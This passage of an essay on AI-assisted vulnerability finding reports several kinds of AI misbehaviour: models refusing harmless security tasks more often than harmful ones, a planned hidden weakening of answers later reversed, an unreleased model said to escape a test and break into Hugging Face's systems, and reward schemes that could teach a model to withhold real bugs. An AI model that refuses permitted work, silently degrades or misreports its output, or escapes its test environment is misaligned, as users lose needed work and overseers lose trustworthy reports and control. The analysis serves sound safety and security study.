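Most of the models refused the harmless task far more often than the harmful one. Only 18 of 800 attempts at the harmful task ended in a refusal after the agent had looked at the site and recognised what it was. The two tests used different instructions, so the kind of page may not be the only reason for the gap.

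In a third test, the agents had to examine real websites and plan a security assessment without carrying it out. Six of the eight models never refused. When the researchers asked the models about the sites, most recognised them as real, but they had still gone ahead. Planning an assessment is much less harmful than an attack, so the lack of refusals here is less worrying.

The results are more consistent with the competition data than they first appear, because in both studies the refusals seem to depend more on how a request looks than on what would happen if the model complied. If such a model were changed only to refuse less often, it would refuse less legitimate work but help with more harmful requests, just as a model changed only to report fewer findings would raise fewer false alarms but miss more bugs. The agent study doesn't cover source-code review, where the model may have no way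 to learn who owns the code.

### When a refusal looks like a null result

An open refusal slows the work, but the user knows that it still needs doing. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, Hugging Face's usual cloud model refused to help investigate the breach. Hugging Face completed the analysis with the open model GLM-5.2, but the switch delayed its response.

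A hidden refusal gives the user no reason to switch models. A model might report two minor flaws and leave out a serious one because describing it would break a rule. A scanning program might send each file to a model separately, receive a refusal for one, and record no findings for that file. Campbell and colleagues warn that an autonomous agent could fail this way and still report its task as complete. They did not test agents, so this is a prediction, but ordinary programming mistakes could easily cause such a failure.

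The earlier example of 1,000 projects shows the effect on a null result. Of those projects, 300 have a serious flaw. The model reports a flaw in 60% of those 300 and raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound ones. Suppose a safeguard now stops some of the reviews, and the software shows each stopped review as an empty report.

| Reviews stopped | Empty reports on flawed projects | Empty reports on sound projects | Chance of a flaw after an empty report |
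|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 630 | 16% |
| 10% | 138 | 637 | 18% |
| 50% | 210 | 665 | 24% |
| All | 300 | 700 | 30% |

A few hidden refusals do little damage on average, but a user whose work often triggers the safeguards could be in the situation shown in the third row while believing they were in the first. If the software identified the reviews that a safeguard had stopped, the remaining empty reports would keep their original value, as long as the safeguard was no more likely to stop reviews of flawed projects than of sound ones.

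A safeguard that withholds only findings can do the same damage while intervening far less often. Withholding half of all findings, real and false, produces the same numbers as stopping half of all reviews, because the other reviews would have reported no findings anyway. In the example, the safeguard would act on 125 projects instead of 500.

Announcing that a finding was withheld warns the project's owner, but it also shows attackers where to look. Of those 125 projects, 90 would have a serious flaw, so the notice would raise the chance of one from 30% to 72%. Moussouris noted the same problem with Fable 5's biology filter, where the presence or absence of a refusal can reveal information. A block that depends only on the request avoids this because it happens whether or not the code has a flaw.

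Fallback is safer than a silent refusal because another model still reviews the code. Anthropic's apps label the answer with the model that wrote it, but the label helps only if it stays with the result. If a scanning tool combines findings from hundreds of conversations into one report, the reader needs to know which files the weaker model reviewed, because a null result from Opus 4.8 will otherwise look the same as one from Fable.

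According to Zvi Mowshowitz, when Fable 5 launched, the chat apps sent flagged requests to Opus instead, but the API, which other programs use, returned refusals. A scanning tool that uses the API therefore has to handle refusals explicitly. The safest design is to list the affected files as "not reviewed" and try another model.

### Anthropic's reversal on hidden safeguards

Anthropic briefly planned to weaken some of Fable 5's answers without telling the user. The plan covered requests for help developing frontier language models, not security work, where the fallback was visible from the start. According to the system card, the safeguards would make the model less effective by changing the user's prompt or adjusting the model itself. Anthropic estimated they would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

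After strong criticism, Anthropic reversed the decision within 48 hours and made the flagged requests fall back visibly to Opus 4.8. The company apologised in a statement to WIRED and said it had "made the wrong tradeoff" (quoted by Willison, 2026, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*).

Anthropic's reason for hiding the safeguards would apply equally to security. A person who can see each block can keep rewording a request until it passes, so a visible safeguard has to cover a wider range of requests to be as hard to evade as a hidden one. Anthropic warned that making the safeguards visible would therefore lead to more false positives, in which legitimate requests are blocked.

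Mowshowitz argues that hidden safeguards do more harm than visible ones, because everyone who gets a strange answer may suspect interference, including the great majority whose requests the safeguards never touched. He thinks a visible fallback would be less disruptive even if it were triggered ten times as often. The argument is even stronger for code review, because a developer who gets an incomplete list of flaws has nothing to compare it with, whereas a researcher who gets weakened help with a training program may notice that the program performs badly.

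In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be transparent when it declines, though it need not give its reasons. Anthropic considers it dishonest for the model to deliberately weaken an answer and present it as its best. In the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI similarly asks a model either to do its best or to state how its answer falls short. Under both sets of rules, a model may withhold an exploit, but it should not present an incomplete list of vulnerabilities as a full review.

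These rules cover only what the model decides to do. A model may have no way of knowing that other software has changed its prompt, adjusted its internal workings or removed part of its answer, so it can't be relied on to disclose this. The Fable 5 plan relied on such interventions. The maker has to disclose them through the surrounding software, as Anthropic now does with its fallback notices.

### Whether refusal training weakens the reviews a model agrees to do

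Refusal training could also make a review worse without causing a refusal. A model that has learned to avoid describing attacks might put less effort into working out whether an attacker can reach suspicious code. It might then dismiss a real vulnerability as harmless and honestly report that it found nothing. Neither a fallback notice nor a count of refusals would reveal the mistake.

*Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared open models with versions of the same models that had lost most of their tendency to refuse. Both kinds nearly always answered and detected flaws about equally well, but they differed more in locating the faulty lines and repairing Java code. Refusal training may not have caused those differences, since the versions may also differ in other ways. The study did not include separate safeguard classifiers or the frontier models that companies use for the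 hardest reviews.

The earlier work on combining refusal with abstention gives some reason to expect side effects from refusal training. A model's developer could check by testing it on the same patched pairs before and after that training, with some prompts in ordinary wording and others using the security terms that were associated with more refusals in the student competition. If recall fell mainly on the prompts with security terms, the model would probably have learned to hold back on permitted work.

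Outsiders can't run this test by comparing Fable with Mythos, because a difference between them would show the effect of the classifiers around Fable, not the effect of any refusal training they share.

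## Searching widely and checking before reporting

A developer can have the model pass every suspicion to a second process, which tests each one and shows people only those that pass, instead of training the model to withhold doubtful findings. An empty report then means that no suspicion passed the tests, and a log can show what the suspicions were and why they failed, a record that wouldn't exist if the model had learned to withhold them.

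The search can then run at a very low reporting threshold, because nobody has to read its raw output. But the checks can also reject real vulnerabilities, so their error rates matter as much as the search's.

### From a suspicion to a report

Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, built its pipeline from about 450 lines of instructions. Three agents study the code and describe its architecture. Then one "Hunter" agent for each class of attack tries to break the code, and "adversarial validators" try to disprove whatever the hunters report. Microsoft (2026) describes a similar system, codenamed MDASH, in which agents "discover, debate, and prove" bugs.

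The array function from the first section shows what each step of such a pipeline might do:

1. The searching model notes that a negative index would read memory before the array. It doesn't yet need to know whether an attacker could supply one.
2. A second model reads every caller, looking for a check that rules out negative values. If all the callers have one, it drops the candidate and records the lines that settled the matter.
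3. An agent builds the program on an isolated machine with a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it touches memory it should not. It sends the program a network message that leads to an index of −1.
4. Software merges duplicates. If three callers pass on an unchecked index, the search may have produced three candidates for one missing check.
5. A person receives a report with the message that triggers the flaw, the path from the network to the array, and a proposed repair.

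The third step has to start from input an attacker controls. A test that called the function directly with −1 would set off the sanitizer even if every caller ruled out negative values.

Asking the second model to disprove a finding makes sense given how false alarms arise. In more than a third of Claude Code's false alarms in the study by Li, Jiang and colleagues, the agent had stopped reading too soon or overlooked a check or clean-up step. A reviewer looking for these mistakes could catch many of them, but it could also wrongly reject a real flaw. One safeguard is to drop a finding only when the reviewer can point to the code that prevents the attack, and otherwise to keep it as undecided.

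### What the checks remove

In the first section's example, the eager model produced 18 real findings and 499 false ones from 10,000 functions, of which 20 were vulnerable. Suppose a filter keeps 95% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones. Final recall is the search's recall multiplied by the share of real findings the filter keeps, so the filter lowers recall from 90% to 85.5%.

| | Real findings | False alarms | Precision | Missed bugs |
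|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 18 | 499 | 3.5% | 2 |
| After one filter | about 17 | about 50 | 26% | about 3 |
| After a second, independent filter | about 16 | about 5 | 76% | about 4 |

The cautious model in the same example had 50% precision but missed ten vulnerabilities. Two filters give higher precision and miss four.

A filter can do this only if it has information that the search lacked. A second model that reads the same function with the same prompt will repeat many of the first one's mistakes, and the last row of the table would then be far too optimistic. Reading the callers or running the program adds new evidence. Because there are only 517 candidates to check, a developer could use 19 times as much compute on each candidate as the search used on each function without exceeding the search's total.

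An empty report also becomes more informative. In the earlier example, 30% of projects had a serious flaw, and an empty report from a model with 60% recall lowered the chance of a flaw to 16%. If a pipeline with 85.5% recall also reports nothing on 90% of sound projects, an empty report from it lowers the chance to about 6%.

All of this depends on the filter keeping 95% of the real vulnerabilities. In the comparison of filters for AI-agent add-ons, the model that read the whole function kept only 63.5%. At that rate, the 18 real findings would fall to about 11, only slightly more than the cautious model's 10.

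### How many real flaws filters throw away

*Sifting the Noise* (2026) tested three agent frameworks as filters for alerts from conventional scanners. On the OWASP Benchmark, a set of artificial Java test programs, the scanners had a false-positive rate of 98.3%. The best combination of framework and model, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4, cut it to 6.3%. Strong models did better as agents than with a single prompt, which left the rate at 23.0%, but weaker models did not consistently benefit from working as agents. On alerts from the scanner CodeQL in real Java projects, the agents recognised up to 93.3% of the false alarms.

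These figures describe only the false alarms. A filter that rejected every alert would have a false-positive rate of zero and recognise 100% of false alarms, but it would also reject every real vulnerability. The study's conclusion leaves "minimizing the loss of TPs" (true positives, the real findings) to future work, which implies that the agents rejected some real vulnerabilities. Anyone choosing a filter also needs to know what share of real vulnerabilities it rejects. The Codex checker described earlier, for example, rejected every planted false claim but confirmed none of the six real defects.

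Microsoft's May figures for MDASH are more useful because they cover both missed bugs and false alarms. The system found all 21 flaws planted in a test program and raised no false alarms. On past vulnerabilities in two Windows components, its recall was 96% and 100%. This is some of the best evidence that a system can run a long series of checks without losing much recall. But Microsoft chose the tests for its own product, and the flaws in them were already known. The planted-flaw test was also small enough that a system with a true recall of 87% would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

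### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

In November 2026, GitHub and Microsoft published the results of a pilot that used the same codename. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) reports that the scans produced thousands of raw findings. After these findings were checked, the maintainers of six open-source projects privately received 99 reports.

*開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes a trial in which Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned open-source code and GitHub's Security Lab removed duplicate findings. Seven Microsoft researchers then verified the remaining findings by hand and worked out fixes before anyone contacted the maintainers. The projects included the image library ImageMagick and the networking library Netty. By November 15, the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 reported flaws and released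 14 of the fixes.

More than 95% of the raw findings therefore never reached a maintainer. Some were duplicates, and others presumably failed the researchers' checks. 商傳媒 does not break down the discarded findings or mention anyone searching them for real vulnerabilities.

The researchers averaged about two days of manual checking per project. Even if all seven worked full days throughout, that comes to about 670 hours for the six projects, or at most 20 minutes per raw finding if there were 2,000. That is seldom enough to rule out a subtle flaw, so either the automatic steps had already removed most of the findings or the researchers dismissed many of them quickly. The pilot is good evidence that checking can produce reports worth a maintainer's time, but it provides no estimate of how many real flaws the process discarded.

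### Anthropic's two routes

Anthropic has run a larger pipeline with human checks and, since October 2026, a faster one without them. In the slower route, as Anthropic explained in May, people reproduce the flaw, reassess its severity, look for an existing fix and write a detailed report. Six outside security firms now do much of this work. Anthropic publishes the totals on a dashboard:

| To November 2, 2026 | Findings |
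|---|---|
| Candidates from Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers by this route | 1,862 |
| Sent to maintainers without this review | 3,225 |
| Fixed, from either route | 629 |

The 94.2% is generous because, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains, it includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example those outside what the project promises to protect against. The firms also prioritized findings of high or critical severity, so the rate may not hold for the roughly 28,000 candidates that had gone through neither route.

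Duplicates can also get through a long series of checks. In November, Anthropic lowered its count of reported findings after discovering that many duplicated others it had reported.

Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet had the capacity to report many bugs it has confirmed. A maintainer who has heard nothing therefore can't tell whether the models found nothing or a confirmed flaw is waiting to be written up. A team that wants its pipeline's null results to be trusted should state how many candidates it has not yet checked.

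Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites this shortage of human reviewers as the reason for OSS-Scanner, which later reported 45 findings to curl. Finding candidates has become much easier. On CyberGym, an academic benchmark, the share of vulnerabilities that models find rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026.

OSS-Scanner sends its reports directly to projects that sign up. Agents cross-check the findings, but no person does (Cornelißen, 2026, *OSS Scanner*). Each report includes a way to reproduce the flaw and, where possible, the change that introduced it and a proposed fix. The project supplies the build instructions, and the scan runs without internet access.

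*Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of an early version in which penetration testers examined 97 findings of high or critical severity from 48 projects. They judged that 85 were fit for an ordinary vulnerability report, 11 were real duplicates, and one was wrong. Cornelißen objects that the sample left out findings of medium and low severity, where maintainers would do much of the tedious sorting, and that the testers normally check findings for Anthropic.

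Results at individual projects suggest that the agents are good at rejecting invalid findings but worse at judging what counts as a vulnerability. At wolfSSL, an encryption library, 72 of 74 reports were valid, but only five led to entries in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. The curl team found that most of the reports it received described ordinary bugs. Anthropic acknowledges that the scanner can exaggerate severity or misunderstand a project's security assumptions. Maintainers can now tell it which inputs to treat as hostile and how to rate severity, which should help prevent these errors. The published figures don't cover the candidates that the scanner's own agents rejected.

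### Who pays for the checking

An OpenSSL engineer told Anthropic that a report with a working exploit is nearly "job done", because an engineer can verify it at once. Other reports take much longer. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) says each report takes two to eight hours, which few volunteers have planned for. At that rate, the 517 raw candidates in the worked example would take about 1,000 to 4,100 hours, and the 67 left after one filter would take about 130 to 540.

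Sending raw output to maintainers can also cause missed bugs. QEMU, a program that simulates computers, received 120 seemingly valid issues from one reporter within a few minutes. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, writes that bad reports have become harder to recognise. The project's members have had to debate how much effort to spend on doubtful reports, because they worry about overlooking a genuine flaw. A benchmark would count a finding as a detection even if an exhausted volunteer never read it and the bug stayed unfixed.

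OSS-Scanner is voluntary and intended for projects that already keep up with verified reports. Cornelißen objects that the fast route helps the projects that need it least, while a small library that two people maintain in the evenings has to wait for Anthropic's reviewers. The criticism is fair about who benefits, but sending the small library unchecked reports would probably be worse than making it wait.

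Maintainers still have to fix the flaws that checking confirms. A Netty maintainer in the GitHub pilot said the bottleneck was now fixing flaws rather than finding them. Maintainers had fixed 56% of the flaws in the pilot's reports, compared with 12% of all the flaws Anthropic had reported. The researched fixes in the pilot's reports probably helped, but the six projects had also received funding for security work and agreed to take part.

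### Ranking findings instead of deleting them

A filter doesn't have to delete anything. It can sort the findings into confidence bands and let each reader decide how far down to go. Here is one way the 517 candidates might divide, with the same totals as before:

| Band | Real | False | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced from outside input | 12 | 2 | 86% |
| Supported by the second model, not reproduced | 5 | 48 | 9% |
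| Second model found a reason to doubt it | 1 | 449 | 0.2% |

A volunteer could read only the top band, while a bank might also pay someone to work through the middle one. Both can see what they have left unread, which a single filtered list would hide. The labels need testing on the kind of code in question, because a "high confidence" band is useful only if most of its findings there are real.

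Keeping the bottom band also lets the developer audit it, although random sampling is slow. A person who read 50 of its 450 candidates would have only an 11% chance of seeing the one real flaw. Mixing known vulnerabilities into the candidates and counting how many the checks reject takes less work. If 95 of 100 survived, the true share that survives the checks would probably be between 89% and 98%.

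### Flaws that resist checking

Memory errors suit this approach because a sanitizer detects them regardless of what the program is for. A missing access rule, as in the earlier web shop example, produces no crash. An agent can test for one by creating two customer accounts and trying to open one's invoices from the other. If the page opens, the agent still has to know that the shop meant to forbid this. That is obvious for invoices, but it may not be for the documents of two colleagues in the same company.

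Of the public vulnerability catalogue entries listed on Anthropic's dashboard, about two-thirds are memory errors and only two are labelled "broken authorization". One of these two was in Gitea, a code-hosting program, where a key meant for one repository gave access to data in others. Agents and reviewers can therefore confirm such flaws when the intended rule is clear. The imbalance may be partly due to the choice of projects, many of which are written in C, but a pipeline that accepts only bugs that cause a crash would certainly make it worse.

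Reproducing a crash doesn't always settle whether it is a security problem. Bennée describes a report of nearly 4,000 words on QEMU's migration feature, which moves a running virtual machine to another computer. The report came with a program that tampered with the data in transit and made the receiving side abort. The failure was real, but it was hard to tell whether it mattered for security, and Bennée expected that a specialist would have to decide.

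Safeguards on the public models from Anthropic and OpenAI block exploit writing, which can also stop the proof step. A pipeline built on such a model could find a flaw and then fail to prove it for reasons unrelated to the code. This may be less of a problem for memory errors, because Fable 5.1's policy permits simple inputs that demonstrate a flaw. The pipeline should record a blocked test as undecided rather than failed.

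### Whether checked findings could train better null results

A pipeline like this produces thousands of findings labeled as confirmed or rejected, which seem well suited to reinforcement learning. The confirmed findings are much more reliable than the labels in most research datasets. The rejected ones are less reliable, because a finding that nobody could reproduce may be either a false alarm or a real flaw that is hard to check.

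Penalizing findings that a check failed to reproduce as if it had disproved them could teach a model to withhold real bugs. Suppose a confirmed finding earns 1 point, an unconfirmed one loses 4, and reporting nothing earns 0. Suppose also that the checks confirm 95% of real memory errors but only 60% of real access flaws. A model that is certain of a memory error averages 0.95 − 4 × 0.05, or 0.75 points, by reporting it. A model that is just as certain of an access flaw averages 0.6 − 4 × 0.4, or −1 point, so it would learn never to report access flaws. Giving unreproduced findings 0 points and penalizing only disproved ones would remove this incentive.

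The verdicts also don't cover code on which the model raised no suspicion, so null results there still need labels. Later searches could supply some. OSS-Scanner's repeat scans look for new flaws and for ones that earlier scans missed, so a confirmed flaw in unchanged code shows that the earlier null result was wrong. Developers could get similar labels sooner by training on old versions of much-studied projects and comparing the model's answers with all the flaws that people and other models have found since. If years of further searching found nothing in a part of the old code, a null result there could still be wrong, but it would deserve more reward than a null result on code that nobody had searched again.
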